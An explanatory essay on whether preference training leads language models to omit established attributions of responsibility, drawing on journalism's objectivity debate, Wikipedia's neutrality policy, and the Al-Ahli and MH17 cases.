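# Neutral tone and truth about blame in language models trained on preferences

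## Tone, attribution and preference training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behaviour through preference training, which teaches them to produce answers that people, or models standing in for them, judge to be the better of two. These judgments often favour a measured, balanced tone, which most readers probably want on subjects such as wars and industrial accidents. Who did what, however, is a matter of fact rather than tone. The question is whether training that rewards calm wording also teaches models to omit or blur who was responsible for an event when the evidence has settled it.

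### How preference training works

A language model starts out as a program for continuing text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a large model at this early stage, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a stray fact about the calendar. To turn such a model into a chatbot, developers first train it on many examples of questions with good answers, and then apply preference training. OpenAI set the classic recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT.

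Preference training begins with a rater picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers collect a large number of these choices across many prompts and raters.

Developers then train a reward model on these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, or score. Training adjusts it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater would choose one answer over the other. The finished reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

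In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats until the scores stop improving. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

Raters choose between whole answers without giving reasons. Suppose a rater prefers a calm answer that omits the culprit to an angry answer that names one. The record doesn't show whether the rater chose it for its tone or for the omission. Raters also give some faults more weight than others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that factual errors lowered overall ratings far less than refusals to answer did.

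Lambert describes preference training as largely about style. One of the book's examples compares a blunt reply to someone panicking about a presentation with a warm one. If preference training changed only style, it would not make attributions of blame less accurate. Lambert thinks it is a mistake to treat training after the first stage as only about style, but the book's evidence comes mostly from mathematics and reasoning, where a program can check the answer. Whether preference training changes which facts an answer includes is a separate question.

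### Raters, AI judges and written principles

The rater is now often another model, mainly because of price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human comparison at about $1.30 and that of a comparison written and labelled by AI models at one to two cents. A thousand dollars therefore buys 769 human comparisons or, on everyday helpfulness, roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. The researchers trained three small open models on each kind. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Human data never matched synthetic data on summarising, and matched it on helpfulness only at $13,000, for two of the three models.

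That result calls for some caution because an AI judge also did the final scoring, and it may favour data that another AI judge labelled. Banerjee and colleagues checked the scoring judge against two of the paper's authors on 50 helpfulness comparisons. The two people agreed with each other 80% of the time, and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with each person nearly as often as they agreed with each other, though 50 comparisons is a small sample.

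AI judges often work from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle from a list, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then uses that choice just as it would use a human's. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long explanatory document, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this document to generate training data, including "rankings of possible responses". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's counterpart, the Model Spec, as a target for both training and evaluation but does not give the training procedure. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that the company has since reorganized the document around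 five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

A newer variant is the rubric, a checklist for a single prompt that an AI judge applies item by item. Lambert reproduces one for a request about museum exhibits. Some of its items cover content (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture) and others cover engaging language. Unlike a plain choice between two answers, a rubric can in principle include one item for tone and another for whether the answer names who acted.

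People are still part of the process. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgments are consistent but more biased. If one rater in fifty dislikes any sentence that accuses somebody, the effect on training is slight, but an AI judge with the same dislike can skew the whole dataset.

### Four questions in "who is to blame?"

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Twelve people die in a factory fire. An official inquiry finds that the owner had locked two exits and that the twelve died because they could not get out. Someone then asks a chatbot who is to blame.

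The question of blame combines four questions: who acted, what the act caused, whether the owner was morally at fault, and whether the owner was legally liable. The inquiry has answered the first two by finding that the owner locked the exits and that this caused twelve deaths. People who accept all of its findings can still disagree about the other two for years.

Philosophers draw the same distinction between causing an outcome and being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a standard example, in which a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful whether they deserve blame for it. The factory owner might have locked the exits to keep thieves out, believing the building was empty, or to keep the workers at their machines. Most people would judge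 the owner very differently in the two cases, though the act and the deaths are the same.

Legal liability depends instead on which country's law applies, what standard of proof the court uses, and whether the law holds the owner or the company responsible. A criminal court can acquit an owner and a civil court can then order the same owner to pay damages. Some safety laws penalise a locked exit whatever the owner believed. Once a court has ruled, though, the ruling is itself a fact, and a model can report it without judging whether the court was right.

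An attribution is a statement of who did what and what harm it caused. Blame is the further judgment that the person or body responsible was morally or legally at fault. *Praise and Blame*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that identifying an act with a person does not necessarily imply fault.

In everyday speech, "to blame" can simply mean "the cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the example of saying that a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour. Somebody who asks who is to blame for the fire may likewise want to know only who caused it. A chatbot that replies that blame is a complex matter on which people disagree has said something true about moral fault, but has skipped the two questions with known answers. There are decent reasons for a model to stay out of the moral argument, but they don't justify leaving out who locked the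 doors.

A calm answer can state that the owner locked the exits, and it can also state that the owner was at fault, even if blame itself requires emotion. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Some hold that blame is a judgment a person can make without any feeling. Others, including R. Jay Wallace, hold that a person who blames must feel something like resentment or indignation. But they still allow that someone can calmly judge another person blameworthy; they just don't call that judgment blame.

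### Four answers about the fire

The table gives four short answers to the question about the factory. They differ in whether the wording is calm or heated and whether they state what the owner did.

| | Names the owner's act | Does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm** | "Twelve people died in the fire. The official inquiry found that the owner had locked two exits and that the twelve could not get out." | "Twelve people died in the fire. The official inquiry found that two exits were locked and that the twelve could not get out." |
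| **Heated** | "It is sickening. Twelve people died in that hellish fire. The official inquiry found that the owner had locked two exits and that the twelve could not get out." | "It is sickening. Twelve people died in that hellish fire. The official inquiry found that two exits were locked and that the twelve could not get out." |

The calm answer that names the act uses no loaded words and expresses no emotion, so it is neutral in tone, and it is also accurate. The other calm answer has the same tone and contains no false statement, but it leaves out the owner. Describing an act without naming who did it is agent omission. Here it is also evasion, which means omitting or blurring an attribution that is established and relevant to the question. The heated answers differ from each other in the same way. A model can therefore change either its tone or its attribution without changing the other.

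The heated answers in the table above direct their feeling at the fire, but real ones seldom separate tone from blame so clearly. An angry writer would more likely call the owner a callous murderer, and "murderer" is a claim about intent that the inquiry's findings don't support. A rater who marks that answer down has a good reason beyond a preference for calm. Ordinary preference data is therefore hard to interpret, because heat, attribution and unsupported blame tend to occur together. Researchers address this by using matched answers that differ mainly in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) does this for vagueness and four other traits.

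Agent omission is easy to miss, even for a checker who has the source. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three AI models retell about 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a story from an assigned narrator's viewpoint. One article reported that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. In the story version, narrated by a neutral observer, the two talk and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The sentence is in the active voice and contradicts nothing in the article, but it omits the man as the alleged attacker.

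Among 562 stories in which a claim-by-claim check found no contradiction of the source, AI judges flagged 34% for distorting who did what to whom, or why. Two judges agreed on only 27 stories, so 34% is better read as the upper end of a range than as a firm rate. The models were also following instructions to write fiction-like stories, and Park and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training. Their example does show that checking an answer for false statements will not reveal when it leaves out who was responsible.

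Graders can at least try to score tone and attribution separately. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes instructions for an AI grader that compares two replies to a post from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The grader must decide whether both replies assign fault for the act in the same way, and must disregard a sympathetic opening, extra advice, tone and length. This grader judges moral fault, which is harder to determine than attribution, but the same kind of instruction would work for the factory owner example. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in its March 2026 rules for models, which let a model infer from context what tone a user wants but require an explicit instruction to override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

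### The day after the fire

On the morning after the fire, before any inquiry, survivors said that two exits would not open, but nobody had established why. The calm answer that names the owner's act would have been a guess at that point, and a damaging one if the cause turned out to be a jammed bolt. A good answer that morning might have read: "Twelve people died in the fire. Survivors say that two exits would not open. Investigators have not yet established why."

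This is warranted restraint, which means withholding an attribution or a judgment of blame because the evidence does not support it. On that morning the fire is an open event, meaning that the available evidence does not yet establish an attribution. After the inquiry it is a settled event, and repeating the good answer from the first morning word for word a year later would be an evasion. A rater who sees only the text, and does not know what investigators had found when it was written, cannot tell whether it is warranted restraint or evasion.

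How to judge a model's answer also depends on the evidence available to it. A language model's training text stops at some date. If the inquiry reported after that date, the answer of a model without web search will be out of date, which is a different kind of fault. The cutoff date doesn't explain the same answer from a model that can look up the inquiry or has been given the report.

A restrained answer can also give a good deal of information. The morning-after answer reports what the survivors say and attributes it to them. Without "survivors say", it would present their claim as fact, an error that Park and colleagues call claim laundering and count as a distortion in its own right.

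Many events are only partly explained. An inquiry into a fire might establish who locked the exits but never find out how the fire started. An answer should then state who locked the exits and say that the cause of the fire is unknown. A model can treat blame the same way, stating what the owner did and adding that prosecutors have not decided whether to bring charges.

Real cases will be harder to sort than this one. In Park and colleagues' study, the three researchers relabelled by hand 50 of the cases on which the AI judges had disagreed. They came closer to agreeing on whether a distortion had occurred than on whether it was warranted. Where the judges had split over warrant, the researchers' agreement was slightly worse than chance. "Warranted" there meant that the assigned narrator's viewpoint justified the change, which is a looser test than whether the evidence supports an attribution.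 Raters should do better if they are given an inquiry's findings to check against.

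## What the debate over journalistic objectivity shows

A newspaper reporter covering the factory fire also has to choose a tone and decide whether the evidence is good enough to name the owner. American journalists call their standard for such decisions objectivity, and they have argued about it for a century, partly because the word has several meanings. In a discussion that Kelly McBride (2023) moderated for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, the press scholar Tom Rosenstiel distinguished three. The first, the dictionary sense, is having no point of view, which nobody achieves. The second, used by academics, is a method for keeping one's biases in check. The third, added by newsrooms, is a style of presentation in which reporters sound neutral and never write "I". A rater who prefers an answer for its calm wording is rewarding the style. Much of the debate concerns what happens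 when reporters adopt the style without the method.

### Objectivity as protection from critics

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman gave the classic account of why reporters hold on to the style. For her 1972 article "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual", she observed the newsroom of a metropolitan daily and recorded how its staff criticised one another's stories. Reporters there worked to deadlines, feared libel suits and expected reprimands from their superiors. When somebody attacked a story, they answered that it was objective, which Tuchman compared to a Mediterranean peasant hanging garlic around the neck to keep off evil spirits.

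Tuchman defines a ritual as a routine procedure that has little or only indirect bearing on its official goal. Her example is the nineteenth-century habit of bleeding patients to cure a fever. A ritual is strategic when people use it to avoid criticism.

Tuchman imagines a US senator claiming that the Soviet Union is ahead in building a certain missile. The reporter cannot check this before the deadline and may never be able to. But the reporter can establish that the senator made the claim, and newsrooms treat "the senator said A" as a fact even when A is false. Printing that alone would look like a favour to the senator's party, so the reporter calls the secretary of defense, who says the claim is wrong. The reporter cannot verify the denial either, but the story now presents two sides without endorsing either. Tuchman extends the example to five people, including the leader of a pacifist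 group and a presidential spokesman, each making a claim that nobody has checked. Newspapers say this lets readers decide, but Tuchman thinks it invites them to pick the version they already like, since all five appear equally credible.

Quotation works in a similar way. One reporter watched a delegation visit a federal prosecutor after the killing of Black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina, and thought the prosecutor was rude. The reporter questioned a priest from the delegation until the priest used the word "rude", and later said that this kept the reporter's own opinion out of the story.

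Tuchman does not dismiss all such procedures. By her definition, a ritual can even be the best known way to reach its goal. In another of her cases, a landlord had left a building without heat in freezing weather, and a senior editor, worried about a libel suit, would not run the story until it quoted more tenants. But quoting several tenants also gave readers better evidence than quoting one, whereas the secretary's bare denial did not help them learn the truth about the missile.

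The article draws on about ten incidents, nearly all from one newspaper, and Tuchman did not count how often the rituals led to a misleading story, so it is better read as an explanation of a habit than as a measurement of its harm. Still, the explanation fits preference training uncomfortably well. Reporters at the paper guessed what the city editor would like, the city editor guessed what more senior editors would like, and so on up to the owner. Editors explained at length what they disliked but rarely explained their praise. People in such a chain can settle on a safe formula even if none of them wants an evasive story.

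### The view from nowhere

Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, criticised the same habit in a 2010 essay on his blog PressThink. He called it the "view from nowhere", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Rosen used the phrase as a criticism, although Nagel's book of that title defends objectivity, as Rosenstiel pointed out in the Poynter discussion. In Rosen's account, a reporter who displays no views is trying to win trust. The reporter takes a position midway between two opposed sides, calls it impartial, and uses it as a defence when either side complains of bias. Rosen objects that this position gives the reporter unearned authority, since a reporter can take it without knowing which side is right.

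Rosen accepts objectivity when it means grounding claims in facts that others can check. His alternative is for reporters to disclose their own perspective and then show their evidence, so that readers can judge both.

The midpoint also moves when one side moves. Students at Harvard's Kennedy School showed this in a 2010 paper on waterboarding, in which an interrogator pours water over a restrained prisoner's covered face. From the early 1930s to 1999, the *New York Times* called the practice torture, or implied that it was, in 44 of 54 articles. From 2002 to 2008 it did so in 2 of 143. The practice was much the same, but the US government had begun to use it and to deny that it was torture. The *Times* explained that using the word had come to mean taking sides in a political dispute, and that it preferred to give readers the information to decide for themselves.

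The newspaper's choice of words is partly defensible. Torture is a legal term as well as an everyday one, and a reporter can describe exactly what an interrogator did to a prisoner without using it. If the articles did so, readers still got the facts without the label. But the figures count against the view that neutral vocabulary depends only on evidence, because a denial by a powerful party was enough to change it.

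### Lowery's case for moral clarity

Wesley Lowery, a reporter who had spent years covering police violence, brought the argument to a much wider audience with a *New York Times* op-ed, *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists*, published in June 2020 during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. According to CJR's *Objectivity isn't a magic wand* (2020), the op-ed's central charge was that what counted as objective truth had been decided almost exclusively by white reporters and their bosses. Lowery asked for "moral clarity" instead of euphemism.

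The best example in *A Test of the News* (Lowery, 2023) is "officer-involved shooting", a phrase that news organisations took from police press offices. It mentions an officer but doesn't say who fired. Lowery prefers "police shooting", though that could also mean that police were shot. "A police officer shot a man" removes the doubt by changing the grammar, without a change of tone. Lowery's other examples are "racially charged" and "racially tinged", which outlets use for remarks he would call racist. He holds that once the weight of the evidence is clear, concealing it is a moral failing as well as a journalistic one.

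Critics took this as an attack on objectivity itself, and they could quote Lowery in support. Open to Debate, a debating programme, cites Lowery's description of "objectivity-obsessed, both-sides journalism" as a failed experiment. The historian David Greenberg (2023), in *The War on Objectivity in American Journalism*, answers that two stories of 2020, Donald Trump's claims of election fraud and the coronavirus, showed how much a democracy needs reporting without a political slant. Greenberg also doubts that a daily journalist working at digital speed can work out the right moral position on a political question.

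Lowery returned to the subject in 2026, in *On journalistic "objectivity"*, and insisted that he had never asked anyone to replace objectivity. It was raining in Washington as he wrote, and he said a reader should not come away neutral on whether the ground outside his home was wet. He objects that newspapers break their own standard, for instance by publishing the police account of a shooting without trying to reach the person the police shot.

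Lowery is asking for two different things, and Greenberg's objection applies mainly to one of them. A reporter who writes that an officer shot a man needs only evidence about who fired. Writing that a politician made a racist attack also requires judging the remark, and here the worry about speed and competence has some force. Lowery's example is Trump's call for a group of congresswomen to "go back" to the countries they came from. A reporter could quote those words and add that three of the four women were born in the United States, and most readers could then judge the remark for themselves. Lowery would probably reply that editors left the judgment to readers to avoid offending some of them, and there is no neutral way to settle which of the two is right. But that disagreement is about blame, so it doesn't justify writing "officer-involved shooting".

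### The defence: a method and not a tone

Defenders of objectivity agree with more of this than the heated debate suggests. Kovach and Rosenstiel, in *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, argue that the people who first promoted objectivity wanted a consistent, open way of testing information because they believed journalists were biased. They write, "The method is objective, not the journalist." The historical record seems to support them. Streckfuss, in *Objectivity In Journalism*, traces the word to the 1920s, when it meant a rigorous reporting procedure with roots in scientific naturalism, and its supporters saw it as a cure for emotional and jingoistic newspapers.

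On this account, a neutral voice is an optional and often helpful way to signal that a reporter has followed the method. Without verification, it becomes "a veneer covering something hollow". Nieman Reports' *Principle No. 3*, a longer extract from the same book, gives five rules for verification: add nothing that was not there, never deceive the audience, be open about methods and motives, rely on your own reporting, and exercise humility. A writer could follow or break all five in either an angry or a calm voice.

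Kovach and Rosenstiel also describe a danger that critics of false balance tend to overlook. A reporter can choose sources who will voice the reporter's own opinion and then write the story in a neutral tone, which they call a form of deception. Tuchman's reporter with the priest came close to doing this. Their later book *Blur*, in a passage that AJR quotes, calls the neutral voice a "cloak" for steering readers towards a conclusion. Calm wording can therefore imply an accusation as easily as it can omit one.

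Martin Baron, who formerly ran the newsrooms of the *Boston Globe* and the *Washington Post*, is objectivity's best-known living defender. In a March 2023 talk, reported in Brandeis University's *Defending objectivity in journalism*, he rejected the idea that objectivity means neutrality, or equal weight for both sides when the evidence points overwhelmingly one way. CommonWealth Beacon quotes him as arguing that journalists should be consistent, since they expect judges, prosecutors and doctors to be objective and investigate them when they are not. He also argues that if reporters give up the standard, the public will take them for activists and their findings will lose influence.

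*Marty Baron Shares Insights on His Career, The State of Journalism* (NYU Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 2023) recounts Baron's favourite illustration, which comes from the *Globe*. The day before he started as editor, the paper ran a column about a Catholic priest accused of abusing as many as 80 children. The victims' lawyers said the Church had known and had kept moving the priest from parish to parish, which the Church denied. The columnist ended by saying that the truth might never come out because a court had sealed the documents. At his first news meeting, Baron asked whether the paper could find out who was telling the truth. The *Globe* went to court, got the documents unsealed, and reported in 2002 that the Church had known.

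The column was fair and accurate on the day it appeared, but what happened was still unresolved only because nobody had yet obtained the records. "We may never know" can mean that the evidence can't settle the question or that nobody has looked hard enough.

The New Republic's *The Blind Spots in Marty Baron's Case for Objectivity* accuses Baron of a bait and switch because he answers criticism of what newsrooms do by defending ideals that hardly anyone opposes. The charge is partly fair. Lowery quotes Dean Baquet, a former executive editor of the *New York Times*, who also understood the criticism as a complaint that newspapers don't live up to their own definition of objectivity. Rosenstiel concludes that the two camps differ over terminology but would agree about what good journalism is. In the same discussion, Keith Woods of NPR, the American public broadcaster, was less satisfied with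 that view. He argued that journalism without opinions comes most easily to people with little at stake, so a newsroom can follow a sound method and still start from one community's assumptions about what needs checking.

Neither the critics nor the defenders of objectivity have a principled defence of leaving out an established culprit. The defenders do give the best argument for holding back when the evidence is thin. In *An Argument Why Journalists Should Not Abandon Objectivity*, Jones compares a reporter with a scientist who reports that results are inconclusive because that is the truth about them. Jones also insists that a reporter must not let advocates stage a debate about facts when "the weight of truth is clear".

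Baron applies similar caution to words of blame. Many newsrooms hesitated to call Trump's false statements lies, because a statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and Trump might have been mistaken or self-deluded. Baron adds that a writer cannot take back the most extreme word, and that many readers will focus on it and ignore the underlying facts. These are reasons to be careful with the word "lie", but they don't justify avoiding writing that the statement was false.

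### How Wikipedia separates tone from weight

The English Wikipedia has no newspaper editor to settle these arguments, so its nearly 300,000 volunteers have had to write their rule down. Their "neutral point of view" policy deals with tone and weight under separate headings. Impartial tone means describing a dispute without joining in or using wording that favors or mocks a side. Due weight means that a view's space and standing should match its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of editors' opinions or polls. A view found in almost no reliable source may get a sentence or nothing. The policy expressly rules out false balance, with the flat Earth as the usual example.

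Two further instructions matter for questions of responsibility: editors should not state a seriously contested claim as fact or present an uncontested fact as someone's opinion. If every reliable source accepts that the factory owner locked the exits, writing "critics say the owner locked the exits" breaks the policy, even though its tone is neutral.

In November 2025 these instructions conflicted over the article "Gaza genocide". Editors had created it in December 2023 under a title that began "Allegations of genocide" and shortened the title the next year after a long discussion. By late 2025 the article's opening described, in Wikipedia's own voice, Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025). An administrator locked the page on October 28. On November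 2, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales posted a statement on the article's discussion page as an individual, not on behalf of the foundation that runs the site.

The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, described the exchange in an unfinished draft. Wales has warned that the draft might mislead readers about his views, but it quotes his statement at length, and the part that Gizmodo also printed matches. Wales argued that the claim of genocide is "highly contested", so asserting it in Wikipedia's voice broke a policy that editors cannot waive by consensus. He asked editors to separate reporting on conduct and casualties from "legal characterization". He suggested an opening which stated that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" the characterisation of Israel's actions as genocide, according to Israel National News (2025), a right-wing Israeli outlet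 that credited the *New York Post*.

The editor Bluethricecreamman objected that the wording had come out of dozens of hours of discussion and that Wales was reading the community in bad faith. Another editor, Hemiauchenia, asked why an encyclopedia should give UN bodies and human rights scholars the same weight as obviously partisan governments and commentators. "Because that's what neutrality demands," Wales replied. He said that governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the question, and that Wikipedia's job was to document the debate. When the Signpost's writers drafted their account that winter, the article still called the events a genocide in its first sentence.

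Both openings are calm, so the dispute was not about tone. Hemiauchenia's point was about weight, and the policy supports it, because weight depends on reliable sources and a government's denial of its own wrongdoing is a poor source. Wales's point was about the kind of claim at issue. Genocide in international law requires an intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, so calling Israel's actions genocide involves claims about what its forces did, what harm followed, what its leaders intended and how the law classifies it. A UN commission of inquiry had concluded in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide. Israel rejected the finding, and the International Court of Justice, which was hearing South Africa's case against Israel, had not ruled on the question.

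Wales was right to ask editors to separate conduct from legal characterisation, but his suggested opening did not do so. It would tell readers that some bodies say yes and others no, but not which bodies, how many, or what anybody did in Gaza. An article could follow his advice more closely by stating as fact what Israeli forces did and how many people died, as far as the evidence establishes it. It could then name the bodies that have found genocide, report Israel's denial, and note that the court had yet to decide. Many of the editors would still object that this understates the agreement among scholars, but they would then be arguing about the legal and moral question rather than the conduct.

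### Al-Ahli and the cost of attributing too early

On the evening of October 17, 2023, an explosion on the grounds of the Al-Ahli Arab hospital in Gaza City killed many people sheltering there. Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, soon announced that an Israeli airstrike had killed hundreds. The *New York Times* led its website with the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". Over the next few hours, its editors changed "Israeli strike" to "strike" and then to "blast". Israel's military denied responsibility and blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group that also denied responsibility.

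Six days later the *Times* acknowledged in an editors' note that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them, which left readers with a wrong impression of what was known. The BBC also published a correction. Soon after the explosion, one of its correspondents had said on air that it was hard to see what else it could be but an Israeli strike. The BBC apologised for the speculation but pointed out that the correspondent had not reported as fact that Israel was responsible.

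Later evidence suggested that Israel was not responsible, but it did not settle the question. US intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Israel was not responsible, and much lower confidence about which group was. In November 2023 Human Rights Watch, after studying photographs, videos and satellite images, judged that the likely cause was a rocket-propelled munition of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use. It called for a full investigation because its researchers had not been able to examine any remnants. The death toll also stayed in dispute, with the ministry putting it at 471 and US intelligence at between 100 and 300. The *Times*' own visual investigators concluded that a widely shared video, which Israeli and American officials had cited in support of Israel's account, showed a different event.

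The original headline was calm, but it stated plainly that Israel was responsible and attributed the claim to its source only in the last two words. A better version for that evening might have read, "An explosion at a Gaza City hospital has killed many people. The Hamas-run health ministry blames an Israeli airstrike. Nobody has independently established the cause." After Israel denied responsibility, one more sentence could have reported the denial.

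It is hard to say how much damage the headlines did. Protests broke out across the Middle East that night, and Jordan called off a summit with President Biden, but people in the region were hearing the ministry's claim directly. Still, the case for warranted restraint is strong here, because waiting would have deprived readers of only a few hours of apparent certainty, while a false accusation in the middle of a war can set off events that no editors' note will stop. This reasoning gets weaker as evidence comes in, and eventually staying silent does more harm than assigning blame.

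### MH17 and how attribution becomes firmer

On July 17, 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur crashed in a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people on board. Ukraine and the separatists accused each other within hours, so the first day resembled the night of Al-Ahli. Investigations continued for the next eleven years.

The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and does not assign blame, reported in October 2015 that a warhead from a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, had destroyed the plane. It narrowed the launch site to about 320 square kilometres. Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine conducted a separate criminal investigation. In September 2016 they announced that the crew had fired from farmland under separatist control and that the launcher had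 come from Russia and gone back there. In May 2018 they traced the launcher to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder and of bringing down the aircraft. Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinskiy were Russians who held senior posts among the separatists, and Leonid Kharchenko was a Ukrainian who commanded a separatist unit. They had helped obtain or deploy the missile system. The court acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, whose lawyers had contested the case, because the evidence did not show that he had contributed. The judges accepted that the crew might have mistaken the airliner for a military plane, but held that such a mistake would not change the murder verdict.

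In May 2025 the council of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, decided that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing. Its judges thought the missile crew had most likely mistaken the plane for a military one. They saw no need to establish exactly who had fired, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both its own soldiers and the separatists. Russia denies responsibility and has appealed against the ICAO decision.

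The table gives a calm statement that the evidence would have supported at each stage.

| Date | What a calm, accurate answer could assert |
|---|---|
| July 17, 2014 | "Flight MH17 has crashed in eastern Ukraine with nearly 300 people on board. Ukraine and the separatists accuse each other of shooting it down. Nobody has independently established the cause." |
| October 2015 | "A Buk missile fired from eastern Ukraine destroyed flight MH17 and killed all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board did not determine who fired it." |
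| September 2016 | "Criminal investigators have found that a crew fired the missile from separatist-held farmland, using a launcher that came from Russia. Russia denies this." |
| May 2018 | "Investigators have traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. Russia denies involvement." |
| November 2022 | "A missile from separatist-held territory brought down flight MH17. A Dutch court has convicted three men of murder for their part in it and acquitted a fourth." |
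| July 2025 | "Russia was responsible under international law for shooting down flight MH17, the European Court of Human Rights has ruled. Russia rejects this." |

No row is more emotional than the one above it. The parts of the attribution were also established at different times: the weapon by 2015, the launch site and the launcher's origin between 2016 and 2018, and individual guilt in 2022. Nobody has yet publicly identified the crew. In 2023 the criminal investigators reported strong indications that Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the missile system, but they suspended their work because they did not have enough evidence to prosecute anyone else. The statement "Putin ordered the downing of MH17" would still go beyond the evidence.

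It is debatable when the launch site became a settled fact. In 2016, a careful writer had grounds to begin the claim with "investigators have found", because the investigating team included Ukraine, a party to the conflict, but not Russia. By 2022, independent judges had tested the evidence against a defence team's arguments, and there was little need for the qualification. A writer does not always have to wait for a court ruling, and Russia's denial does not leave the question open. An answer should report the denial, but briefly, because it is unsupported.

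### What carries over to models

Most of the argument applies directly to language models. A neutral tone is no more evidence that anyone checked the facts in a model's answer than in a newspaper article. Raters or AI judges could also score answers on due weight, using Wikipedia's rule, separately from tone. Tuchman's explanation applies in a weaker form. A model has no career to protect and won't be sued, though its developer might be, but training can still favour protective formulas if the people or models who rate answers react as the editors she studied did. Her newsroom research can't show whether they do, so that would have to be tested in experiments on raters.

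The remedies carry over less well. Baron's response to a balanced but uninformative column was to send reporters after the documents. A model cannot ring a tenant to ask whether the heating is on or go to court to unseal a file. Even with web search, it depends on what others have found and published, so it cannot follow Kovach and Rosenstiel's rule about relying on one's own reporting. It can follow their rule about openness by naming the investigation behind an attribution of blame, which helps a reader more than a level tone does. It could also adapt Rosen's advice to disclose where one is coming from by stating which sources its answer rests on and when they date from.

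Dates matter more for a model than for a newspaper, whose readers can see when an article appeared. A model's training text contains the first reports of an event alongside later corrections and verdicts, and nothing guarantees that its answers will reflect the latest of these. A model asked about MH17 in 2026 could give the sentence that suited 2014 as if it were still current. The training text also includes the Al-Ahli headlines and the articles that repeated them. A model that cannot look for newer evidence should state how recent its information is.

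Lowery's remedy for bias is a press made up of many kinds of people, who each notice what others miss. A single model that answers millions of people lacks that variety, and when it gets an attribution wrong, it may repeat the same error to everyone who asks. It may also spread the choices of a few people. Semafor notes that AI chatbots draw much of their information from Wikipedia, so a dispute among dozens of editors over one opening sentence can shape chatbots' answers. Wikipedia readers can find that dispute on the discussion page, but a chatbot's answer may not mention it.

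Scale makes restraint more important when the facts of an event are still unsettled. The *Times* could publish its editors' note where its readers would find it, but someone who read a false accusation in a private conversation with a chatbot will probably never learn that it was false. Scale also makes evasion more harmful. A newspaper that leaves out who fired the missile misleads its own readers, who may see the name in another paper the next day. If a widely used model leaves it out, many people may miss the same fact because they ask no other source. Experimenters have measured how false balance and failing to say who acted affect newspaper readers' judgments, and their findings can help show what the model's users come to believe.

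## How wording in the news changes whom readers hold responsible

Lowery objected to the phrase "officer-involved shooting" because it doesn't say who fired. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) counted how often American television news uses such wording, then ran an experiment to test whether it changes what readers think of the officer. Every version of the story they tested was calm, but the versions differed in grammar, and so in how plainly they stated who had killed whom.

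### Four ways to blur a killing

The clearest sentence puts the person who acted first: "A police officer killed a man." The study compares this with four other structures.

The passive puts the person acted on first, as in "A man was killed by a police officer." The officer moves to the end of the sentence, where a reader may pay less attention, but the sentence still contains every fact in the active version.

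Agent omission leaves out the part of a passive sentence that names who acted, as in "A man was killed." In one broadcast that the researchers quote, a 45-year-old man "was shot after he refused to drop a knife". Viewers learn what the man did just before the shooting, but not who shot him.

Nominalisation turns a verb into a noun, so that "shot" becomes "a shooting". Another broadcast reported that "an officer-involved shooting late Thursday night claimed the life" of a local man, which does not specify who fired.

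An intransitive verb, such as "die", takes no object. Unlike "kill", "die" can describe a death without implying a killer. For example, "The man has died after a shootout with police officers" gives the order of events without stating that the shootout caused the death.

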